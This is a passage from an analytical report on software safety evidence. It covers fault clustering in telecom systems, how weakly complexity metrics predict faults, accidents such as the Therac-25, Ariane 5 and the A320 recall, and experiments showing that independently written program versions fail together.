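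Designers add what the study calls "incidental" complexity through their decisions about architecture, design and implementation. Off-the-shelf software often includes features that the project does not need, and testers must check how those features interact with everything else. NASA also found requirements that were stricter than necessary or that nobody could justify. Simplifying the software can shift complexity to the people who operate it instead of removing it from the system. Managers sometimes left out a function or a repair because operators on the ground could work around the problem.

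Engineers can remove incidental complexity with better design, but removing the rest means giving up some of the mission. Nobody knows how much of the growth was incidental. NASA's centres did not collect software measurements consistently, so the team could not tell from historical data which designs reduced complexity or how well complexity predicted defects.

### Faults concentrate in a few modules

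Telecommunications researchers have better data on the second question because manufacturers of telephone exchanges keep detailed fault records. Telephone exchanges are not safety-critical in the usual sense, but their operators demand high reliability.

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, studied two successive releases of an Ericsson switching system. They randomly sampled 140 new or modified modules from one release and 246 from the next. For each module, they had data on its size, several measures of its complexity, and the faults found in function testing, system testing, site testing and the first year of operation. They counted faults from the last two stages as post-release.

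Two other teams later repeated the analysis. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) covered three projects that developed consumer telecommunications products. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) covered five releases of the software in Ericsson's mobile-network exchanges, with more than 18,000 faults.

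| | Fenton and Ohlsson | Andersson and Runeson | Galinac Grbac and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases or projects | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Pre-release faults in the worst 20% of modules | 60% | 63–70% | 63–80% |
| Share of the code in those modules | 30% | 25–39% | 23–32% |
| Post-release faults in the worst 10% of modules | 80–100% | 59–74% | 39–62% |
| Pre-release faults in modules with no post-release faults | 77–93% | 13–36% | 2–26% |

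All three studies found that a minority of modules contained most of the faults, both before and after release. These modules held only 23 to 39 percent of the code, so their size alone does not explain the concentration. Faults in the 2013 study were probably more clustered than the table suggests, because the study included only modules with at least one recorded fault. Adding the modules without recorded faults would put the same faults in a smaller fraction of the modules.

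### Size and complexity as predictors

If complexity causes faults, measures of complexity should identify the faulty modules. Cyclomatic complexity, a popular measure, counts the independent paths through a piece of code and is usually the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Fenton and Ohlsson found it no better than size at predicting which modules would be prone to faults. Neither replication of their study had the data to test this finding.

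Size predicted faults poorly. In the eight projects of the two replications, the correlation between a module's length and its total number of faults ranged from 0.05 to 0.62. Even at 0.62, length accounts for only about 38 percent of the variation in faults between modules.

A correlation between complexity and faults would also be hard to interpret. Longer modules usually contain more decisions, so cyclomatic complexity rises with size, and a metric can seem to predict faults when it only reflects length. Researchers have to compare modules of similar length before attributing any effect to complexity.

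Dividing faults by lines of code to get a fault density does not solve the problem, because a plot of density against size then has size on both axes. In four of the five releases in the 2013 study, modules of more than 20,000 lines had the lowest fault density. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite work by Khaled El Emam and others, who attribute such patterns to this mathematical artefact, so the result may not be a reason to write big modules. The choice of modules makes the artefact worse here. If every module in the sample has at least one fault, a module of 500 lines has at least two faults per thousand lines, while one of 20,000 lines can have as few as 0.05.

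Results from other software are also modest. In Eclipse, an open-source programming tool that is not safety-critical, the correlations between size and faults ranged from 0.41 to 0.46, and cyclomatic complexity had similar correlations with faults. Another group found that size was the most stable predictor of post-release faults across three Eclipse versions. In a collection of NASA data sets, the code measures that best predicted faults differed between data sets. Galinac Grbac and colleagues conclude that developers have to calibrate a prediction model for their own setting, and that the model may still be quite wrong.

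Some of the other work they review suggests that a module's history is related to how many faults it has. In a large telecommunications product, Parastoo Mohagheghi and Reidar Conradi found fewer faults per line in modules reused from earlier products. Thomas Ostrand and Elaine Weyuker found that fault density tends to fall as a system matures. People have had more time to find and fix faults in older code, which may explain both results even if that code was originally written no better than newer code.

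These findings count against a simple version of premise 2, in which a complexity score shows where the danger is. They are less relevant to Perrow's version, because cyclomatic complexity describes the inside of one module, while his interactive complexity concerns how parts affect each other. Fenton and Ohlsson also tried a metric based on the number of signals that pass between modules. It was the only complexity metric with any support in their data, and that support was weak.

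### From more code to more faults

A system can have more faults as it grows even if size is a poor predictor of faults in individual modules. In a calculation from NASA's study, a spacecraft with a million lines of code has 1,000 defects if one per thousand lines remains after testing. If defects also become ten times rarer with each step up in severity, about 900 are harmless, 90 are of medium severity and 9 could end the mission. An exceptionally good development process might leave one defect per 10,000 lines, or 100 in total. The split by severity is an assumption, and NASA acknowledges that its testing practices may do better than these figures imply.

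The telephone studies illustrate how uncertain such estimates are. Developers found between 0.03 and 0.83 faults per thousand lines after release, depending on the project. At those rates, a million lines would yield 30 to 830 faults. The studies defined "after release" differently, as the original covered a full year of operation and the 2013 study covered only the site tests. But even across the five releases in the 2013 study, which used the same definition, post-release fault density varied by a factor of about four.

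Growth in software size does not by itself show that danger is rising, because the number of faults stays the same if fault density falls as fast as the code grows. By NASA's account, the largest software systems became about a thousand times larger between 1968 and 2009, and much of what engineers had once considered complex became routine as they learned better methods. NASA's team believed that methods had not kept pace with the growth in size, but it had no figures for fault density over time to compare with its figures for size.

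### Modules that look clean because nobody tested them

The studies disagree most sharply in the table's last row. In the original study, modules with 77 to 93 percent of the pre-release faults had none after release, so the modules that looked worst in testing were mostly fine in use. Fenton's own summary, *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* (1999), calls this result devastating for much of the research on software metrics. Researchers had often declared a complexity metric valid because it correlated with pre-release faults, although its purpose was to find the modules that would fail in operation.

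Both replications found the opposite. Modules that had no faults after release accounted for much smaller shares of the pre-release faults than in the original study. In the 2013 study, the correlation between a module's pre-release and post-release faults was positive in every release, ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. For Eclipse it was above 0.9.

Part of the difference comes from the number of faults found after release. When developers find more of them, fewer modules have none, and these clean modules can hold only a small share of the pre-release faults. The published densities imply about 1.4 post-release faults per module in the first of the five mobile-network releases and about 11 in the last, while the share of pre-release faults in clean modules fell from 26 to 2 percent. But post-release fault counts cannot explain the whole difference, because the second release in the original study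 also had about 1.4 per module and its share was 77 percent.

Differences in testing effort are the most likely explanation. A fault is recorded only if somebody triggers it by running the code or notices it while reading the code. Suppose that two modules each contain twenty faults. Testers spend a month on the first and find eighteen, then spend a day on the second and find two. The first looks nine times worse in the pre-release data, but it has only two faults left, while the second has eighteen. When testers spend equal time on each module, a module with more recorded faults probably has more left as well. Either of the patterns in the table could therefore appear, depending on how a company allocates its testing.

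Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe one project where this seems to have happened. The modules that had not seemed fault-prone in testing, 38.4 percent of the total, had 94.4 percent of the faults in the field. The pattern did not recur in the next project, although the same experienced developers used the same tools. The researchers who followed both projects attributed the difference to how much review and testing each had received. None of the three telephone studies had data on testing effort.

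How much a module is used after release biases its fault record in a similar way. A module that customers never run has no operational faults on record, however bad it is. Fenton's summary connects its results to an earlier finding by Edward Adams that a small proportion of the remaining faults causes most operational failures. Rarely used code may be the most important for safety, since it includes the responses to emergencies, but field records are least informative about it.

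### Certification effort and the faults that remain

Fault data might show whether the extra effort that developers of critical software put into certification is worthwhile. The National Research Council describes a comparison of security vulnerabilities in two ordinary commercial products, Microsoft's Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003. Windows 2000 was evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, at the highest level that commercial products usually seek. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and took about three years after the product's release. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft's developers modelled likely attacks and ran tools that search code for errors. Even before it was evaluated under the standard, Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities in the field that Windows 2000 had.

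Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, which evaluators at that level do not look for. About 18 months later, Windows Server 2003 passed an evaluation against the same requirements, so both products passed despite their very different vulnerability records. The comparison has weaknesses. It came from a committee member who had taken part in the work at Microsoft, the two products differed in many other ways, and the number of known vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look for them. The committee also cites a comparison in which a database product with several Common Criteria evaluations had a higher vulnerability rate than one with none.

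*Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) reported on static analysis of aircraft software, which means examining code without running it. German later wrote in CrossTalk that the programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and included flight control, engine control and anti-skid brakes. Some came under Level A, the strictest level in civil aviation, and some under Level B, one step below. Level A differs mainly in requiring tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The analysts found no discernible difference in the rate of anomalies between the two levels.

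The National Research Council reported that the remaining anomalies included many serious, safety-related defects. It took the result to suggest that the extra coverage, at least as developers had applied it to this software, does little to reveal serious defects. In a survey it cites, 59 percent of respondents said that this kind of testing rarely revealed errors, and 12 percent said that it never did. Seventy-five percent found its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive.

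Daniels (2019), who led one of the teams that did the static analysis, disputes the conclusion in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety engineers. He identifies the project as the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, whose Level A and Level B code his team examined. Because the schedule was tight, the analysts had to start before the developers had tested the code, and most of it had not been through the full verification process that the standard requires. If the Level A programs had not yet had their extra testing, there is no reason to expect them to have fewer faults. The counts also included everything the analysts noticed, even spelling mistakes in the documents.

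Daniels was writing more than twenty years after the work and does not know the exact status of every program, but he knows first-hand when the analysis took place, which matters most. The comparison is not evidence that Level A testing works, and it is not good evidence that the testing is useless unless someone can show which programs had completed their tests.

Differences between programs in the same data are easier to believe because they are so large. The worst program, written in C, had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Daniels analysed it himself and found that the code did not match the design and the design did not match the requirements. The best program had four anomalies per thousand lines and was written in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada designed for automated checking. Daniels (2014) wrote in an earlier message, *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, that the average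 Ada program had far fewer defects than the average C program, though the best C program was better than the average Ada one. Because the sample included only one SPARK program, the data cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the team. Daniels had worked for companies that developed SPARK and its tools.

Static analysis of software that has already passed certification avoids the problem of timing. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026), a talk by a specialist at the British safety consultancy Adelard, covers the issues that arise when analysts examine software certified to a high level of safety integrity. At safety integrity level 2, a continuously operating system is allowed at most one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years. A fault that analysts find in such a system may never have caused a failure anywhere, so neither a clean service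 record nor a list of such faults is enough to show whether the system meets its target.

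## Accidents and recalls involving conventional software

Accident investigations can show how a defect comes to hurt someone, which fault counts cannot. The cases here all involve conventional software, meaning programs written by people, with no learned parts. Three questions matter for the argument about proof: whether the code departed from its specification or the specification itself was wrong, whether parts of the system interacted harmfully, and whether a proof would have caught the problem.

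### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Because nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, points out, the standard account is a reconstruction from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that some patients died and others suffered serious injuries. (The National Research Council's later figure of more than five deaths would mean that all six patients died.)

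Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had helped build two earlier models by adding a computer to machines that already worked without one. One of these, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to stop the machine from operating unsafely. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all of the hardware safeguards. One person wrote the program over several years, reusing routines from an earlier model.

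The program ran several tasks at once, and they communicated through shared variables. Nothing prevented one task from changing a variable while another was using it. This kind of fault is called a race condition, because the result depends on which task reaches the variable first. For example, one task might read the prescribed treatment just before another records the operator's correction, leaving part of the machine set up for the wrong treatment. Leveson and Turner concluded that race conditions played an important part in the accidents.

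Such a fault is hard to find by testing because it appears only when events happen with particular timing. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if the software had never failed in that time, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that it failed, on average, no more than about once every 900 hours.

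AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification.

AECL was also slow to believe the reports. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed and modified a small switch, then told users the machine was now safer. In February 1986 it assured a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although a patient in Georgia had sued the company four months earlier. A hospital in Tyler, Texas, got a similar answer after an overdose in March. The hospital looked for the electrical problem AECL had suggested, found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. No one found a software fault until the machine overdosed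 another patient four days later.

Leveson and Turner treat the faults as coding errors. It is harder to say that the code departed from its specification, because a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that there seemed to be hardly any documentation of a specification. A proof could have exposed the race conditions if someone had written down the obvious requirement that the beam must never come on unless the whole machine is set up for the prescribed treatment. The proof would have had to cover every order in which the tasks could run, including the rare ones that testers missed.

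### Ariane 5's number conversion

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these systems, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software.

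The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers let this part run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a late hold in the countdown would not force them to repeat an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it to avoid changing software that worked.

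Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the sequence, a variable related to that velocity became too large for the integer format the program was converting it to. The backup unit detected the error and shut down, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read them as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

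The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this type of error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80 percent, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal variable. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

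The Board blamed errors in both specification and design. The specification required the processor to shut down after any error of this kind. Shutting down is sensible after a random hardware fault, because the backup will probably still work. But a design fault disables both units when they run the same program on the same data.

A proof tool can check that a number always fits the format it is converted to, but it must be given a limit on the number's size. A limit based on Ariane 5's trajectory would have made the proof fail and revealed the problem, while one based on Ariane 4's would have let it succeed without showing anything about the new rocket. Without a limit, the tool would have reported the conversion as unproved, which is roughly what the engineers' own analysis did. A proof would probably have helped most by keeping the assumed limit attached to the code. The actual source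 code contained no direct justification for leaving the variable unprotected, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find one in the mass of documents.

The accident is weaker evidence that testing cannot give enough confidence (premise 3), because the failure was certain to occur on the planned trajectory and one realistic test would have exposed it. According to the Board, a ground test using simulated signals from the predicted flight would have been enough, and simulations after the accident reproduced the failure. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but dropped them in 1992 and simulated their output instead.

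### The Los Angeles radio failure

On 14 September 2004, controllers at the Palmdale air-traffic control centre, near Los Angeles, suddenly lost all voice contact with the aircraft they were handling above 13,000 feet over a large part of southern California. A test of the usual length could not have found the fault responsible. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow at least five times. The National Research Council credited their onboard collision-avoidance systems with preventing any collisions, and considered the incident perhaps the most serious near miss involving software up to 2007.

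A countdown timer in the software had reached zero and shut the system down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the fault and was already distributing a fix. Until the fix arrived, staff were supposed to restart the system every 30 days, but had not. A backup system took over and failed within a minute.

If staff had restarted the system on time at every site, its record would have looked excellent. Ten thousand 30-day runs without a failure would add up to 7.2 million hours, but they would not test what happens when the timer runs out. A proof that the system never shuts itself down in service would have had to cover the timer's last value, however long the countdown. But if the specification had let the developers assume a restart every 30 days, the proof would have succeeded and the radios would still have gone silent, because the restart depended on staff and nothing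 in the system enforced it.

### Programs that do what they were told

Airlines around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025) notes that the crashes were blamed on poorly designed flight-control software. Poorly designed software can still meet its specification. For example, a specification might require a program to push the nose down whenever a sensor indicates that it is too high, with no provision for a faulty sensor. A program that pushes the nose down because of a false reading would meet that specification. If the 737 MAX software behaved as specified, formal verification against its specification would have succeeded.

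The National Research Council describes a military accident in which the software's requirements were wrong. A US soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a handheld GPS receiver, noticed a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The receiver had reset the coordinates to its own location, as it was designed to do after a battery change, and three soldiers reportedly died. Neither the battery nor the program had failed. Resetting to the current position is reasonable for a navigation aid, but it becomes lethal when the same device transmits targets.

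In October 2005 an Airbus A319 flying from London to Budapest lost electrical power in the cockpit, including to the radio. The pilots could have restored it, but the necessary action was too far down a list on the display for them to see without first clearing the items above it. The software may well have displayed the list as its designers intended. A proof about the display code would not have helped unless someone had thought to require that the most urgent action always be visible.

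### The Airbus A320 recall

A much larger case twenty years later raised the question of whether software was to blame. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account reproduced by the independent database NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

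The French accident investigation agency, BEA, gave further preliminary details in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The nose was down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The drop probably happened as control switched between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

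On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines to fix affected A320-family aircraft before their next flight. According to Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Radiation from solar flares can corrupt data in a computer, for instance by changing a stored 0 to a 1. Airbus warned that in the worst case the elevator could move by itself and overstress the aircraft's structure. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the order temporarily grounded half of the world's A320-family fleet, and that the version airlines had to remove was meant to protect against loss of control.

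Two days later, Ladkin (2025) argued in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that the public record did not show whether hardware or software was at fault. European regulators had ordered airlines to "replace or modify" the computers, which could mean that the older units had different hardware. Alternatively, L104 might respond to a condition that the earlier version ignored, and corrupted data might trigger that response.

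Airbus's instructions to mechanics suggest that the problem was in the software. On aircraft that could load new software into their computers, mechanics only had to install the previous version, L103+, so Airbus considered the existing hardware acceptable with the older software. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that the function in question depended on software for which Thales was not responsible.

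The official findings are more cautious. The NTSB's account mentions a concern with the software's design as a possible contributing factor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) still listed a malfunction of the computer only as a possible contributing factor. The evidence supports a vulnerability that depended on the software version, but it does not yet establish what caused this drop.

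An ordinary proof about L104 might not have revealed the vulnerability. Such proofs usually assume that memory keeps a value until the program changes it, and radiation breaks that assumption. Developers would have had to prove a stronger property, such as that no single corrupted value can move the elevator dangerously. Another contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* lists established protections, including codes that detect errors and storing critical data three times. The contributor guesses that L104 added a function without giving its data such protection.

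### How often the code is to blame

The Therac-25 is the only one of these cases that clearly involved both coding errors and deaths. This fits MacKenzie's finding that coding errors accounted for only about 3 percent of the failures that developers' mistakes caused in fatal accidents. Leveson and Turner also considered the Therac-25 unusual, because they thought most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, such as omissions or mishandled environmental conditions. This agreement is reassuring, but anyone who collected such accidents at the time probably drew on many of the same cases.

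If future accidents resemble past ones, the 3 percent figure limits what one could expect from proving code alone. But developers of critical systems already put a great deal of effort into checking code against its specification, which may be partly why coding errors cause such a small share of accidents. The figure also depends on how researchers classify accidents. The Therac-25, for example, had almost no written specification, so researchers have to decide for themselves what its program was supposed to do.

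Recall data cover more cases than accident reports but contain less detail. The FDA studied 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7 percent, to faulty software. In 192 of those, developers had introduced the defect when changing the software after its original release.

The National Research Council thought the true incidence of software failures in medical devices was probably much higher, and cited a government survey of more than 1,000 device failures, only 1 percent of which had reached the FDA. Under-reporting on this scale means there were more software failures than the records show, but it implies that software's share was above 7.7 percent only if users report software failures less often than other failures. They may well do so, because a software failure leaves no broken part behind once the program is restarted.

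The share also depends on whether one counts recalls or devices. The FDA's 7.7 percent is a share of recalls, so a recall of ten devices counts as much as one of 100,000. Counted by device, software problems accounted for 41 percent of the pacemakers and implantable defibrillators that manufacturers recalled between 1990 and 2000, or more than 200,000 devices. A software flaw tends to affect every unit that runs the program, whereas a manufacturing defect may affect only one batch. The A320 recall fits this pattern, as does a flaw Toyota discovered in 2005 that could stall 23,900 Prius cars at high speed.

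### Changes to working software

The 192 maintenance defects account for 79 percent of the software recalls in the FDA's study, which supports Littlewood's warning that repairs can introduce faults. The figure does not show that changing software is riskier than writing it, because the study has no figures for how much software was new and how much had been modified. A device may be in use for ten years and receive dozens of updates, so most of its defects could come from updates even if each update is fairly safe.

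Several of the accidents also involved software that had worked elsewhere or in an earlier version. AECL reused routines from older machines, and Ariane 5 flew with Ariane 4's alignment program. Airbus's L104 replaced a version without the vulnerability. Each time, engineers had a good record of past operation, but part of it no longer applied to the new machine or version.

A formal proof can help if developers keep it and rerun it after every change. A computer can recheck thousands of conditions overnight, and developers can then investigate any that no longer hold. This works only if they also recheck the assumptions about the environment. If Ariane's engineers had proved the alignment program safe for Ariane 4 and then reused it unchanged on Ariane 5, rerunning the proof with the old assumptions would have confirmed the old result.

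### Safety as a property of the whole system

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson has a more basic objection to relying on verified software. She and Turner argue that safety is a property of the whole system, so examining the software alone cannot establish it. Their best evidence is that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the deaths in Tyler. The error went unnoticed in the Therac-20 because its hardware interlocks kept the beam from harming anyone.

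Reliable software can also be unsafe. A program is reliable if it rarely departs from its requirements, but those requirements may be dangerous. The receiver that reset its coordinates after a battery change could have done so a million times without an error and been no safer. Conversely, an unreliable program can be harmless if it controls nothing dangerous or if something else catches its mistakes.

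Leveson and Turner therefore warn against blaming an accident on a software error and stopping there. AECL fixed individual faults in the Therac-25 as they came to light, and the accidents continued. Leveson and Turner think almost any complex program would still contain another bug. They want manufacturers to record the reasons for design decisions and make the system safe even when its software is wrong. They also want manufacturers to take users' reports seriously, and a proof about the code would not have persuaded AECL to believe the clinics.

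Hardware backups were an obvious remedy for software faults in the 1980s, but they may be less independent of software now. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups designers still use. A fault in shared software could then disable the backup too, much as one fault stopped both of Ariane's units.

Advocates of formal methods can reply that proof need not be limited to code. Engineers can model the whole system mathematically, including the sensors, the machinery and the people who operate it, and check whether any sequence of events leads to a dangerous state. For the GPS receiver, the National Research Council suggested requiring the target to be a safe distance from the device and having the software check the distance before transmitting. A model that included the battery change would violate this requirement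 even if the code were correct.

Checking requirements and designs has exposed faults before, as with the flawed Z specifications that Rushby reported and the airbag fault that simulation found. The approach also suits accidents in which pilots misunderstand the automation's mode, and the software operates as designed but not as they expect. An analyst can model both the automation and the pilots' understanding of it, then have a computer search for situations where the two differ.

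The reply answers much of Leveson's objection, but someone must still recognise that sending the receiver's own position is a hazard before writing a requirement against it. The National Research Council thought that ordinary hazard analysis, which identifies, before anyone designs the software, how a system could cause harm, should have revealed this hazard. Once the requirement is written, formal analysis can search its consequences far more thoroughly than a person could. But it cannot find a hazard that everyone has left out of the model, and the model may be wrong about how people behave, as the missed restart in California shows.

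These cases also support the claim that complexity raises the risk of failure (premise 2), though they are stronger evidence about interactions than about size. The faults were small. The Therac-25's program ran on a computer with very little memory by modern standards, one number conversion led to the loss of Ariane, and one timer stopped the Los Angeles system. The harm came from connections between parts, or between the software and the people around it.

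### What accident reports leave out

Leveson and Turner show convincingly how moving the Therac-25's interlocks into software could kill patients, but the six overdoses alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Eleven machines were in use, some of them since 1983, and calculating the risk per treatment would require knowing how many treatments they gave. Determining whether the change made treatment more dangerous overall would also require the same figures for older machines.

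Hindsight also makes proof look easier. Once investigators know that Ariane's horizontal variable overflowed, it is easy to name the property that needed proving. Before the flight, it was one item in an enormous programme in which, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, reviewers had successfully dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures. No inquiry will report on the problems they fixed. Judging whether proof would have been a good investment requires comparing the cost of proving all the plausible properties with the harm from the few that turned out to be false.

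Accident reports are also a poor record of the harm that software prevents. When the Los Angeles radios failed, other software on the aircraft warned the pilots in time, but those warnings were reported only because the radios had failed first. A computerised warning that works on an ordinary day rarely leads to an investigation. By contrast, the National Research Council describes a crash that software failed to prevent, that of a Korean Air Boeing 747 in Guam in 1997, which killed about 200 people. The Council judged that a minimum-altitude warning system on the ground would almost certainly have prevented the crash if someone had configured it correctly.

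## Experiments with redundant programs and formally verified programs

Ariane 5's two inertial units failed together because they ran the same program. If each had run a program written by different programmers, one might have kept working. This is the idea behind N-version programming, the main alternative to proof as a protection against software faults. Several teams independently write programs from the same specification. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

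Engineers were already using a simpler form of the idea in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe the Airbus A310, which had two programs controlling its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself, because the aircraft could land safely without it. In Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems could fall back on a safe state, but a system that must keep working needs at least three programs so that the voter can find a majority.

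### Why voting depends on independence

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of their paper on testing times, worked out how much voting can gain. Suppose that each of three versions gives a wrong answer on one input in a million, so p = 10⁻⁶. The system fails when at least two versions are wrong at once. If they fail independently, any given pair is wrong together with probability p². There are three pairs, and adding them up counts a triple failure three times instead of once, so

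P(system fails) = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

The combined system's failure probability is 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour if it receives one input a second. That counts as ultrahigh reliability, although each version alone fails at a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour. About five weeks of testing would be enough to support the figure for p, each version's failure probability per input, with 95 percent confidence.

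If two of the three versions always fail on the same inputs, the voter has no correct majority on those inputs, and the system fails as often as a single version. This failure rate is more than 300,000 times the calculated one, yet tests of the individual versions would give the same results whether their failures were independent or shared.

In general, the probability that two versions fail together is

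P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + c

where c is zero if they fail independently and positive if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Testing each version alone gives no information about c. For the system to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, c must be at least that small too. To show this by experiment, testers would have to run the versions together for as long as it takes to demonstrate the target directly.

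Shorter tests can make versions look independent when they are not. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92 percent chance of producing no coincident failures. The developer might then conclude that the versions are independent and claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour when the true rate is 10⁻⁷. Experiments can therefore disprove independence at modest levels of reliability but cannot establish it at the highest levels.

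### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked independently, all using a specification that had been used in an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

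Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a trusted reference program. The inputs represented unusual events. If one such event happened every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about twenty years of use.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, one would expect about 127 coincident failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on software researcher Derek Jones's blog, Shape of Code. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

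Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes for angles near zero, so two slightly different angles can have cosines that look equal after rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

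However, different faults could also cause coincident failures. Knight and Leveson later reported that many of the faults behind these failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Comparing faults in the code is therefore not enough to predict which versions will fail together.

Voting among groups of three programs still reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the published rates, the average would have fallen to about 0.000001. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the improvement by a factor of more than 30.

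### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They described the programming as casual, the 200 tests as inadequate and the problem as too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

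They explained that the 200 tests only screened programs that the students had already tested. These programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. In two of those experiments, even groups of three programs failed on 10 percent of the inputs in one and 20 percent in the other, though one of the experiments may have used deliberately difficult cases.

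The UCLA study that critics cited most found few identical faults, but its published papers did not test whether the programs failed together more often than expected by chance. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which Knight and Leveson thought left little room for the programs to differ. Their own specification was six pages long and left those choices to the programmers.

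Their strongest answer was that another team had obtained the same result. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a project led by David Eckhardt of NASA, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs. Eckhardt's team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

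The remaining objections are that the programmers were students and that the programs were only a few hundred lines long. Knight and Leveson acknowledged both. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none, but one person is not much evidence about professionals. Knight and Leveson's conclusion was also narrower than their critics suggested. They called N-version programming unproven as a way to reach ultrahigh reliability, but did not call it useless.

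### Versions written by AI

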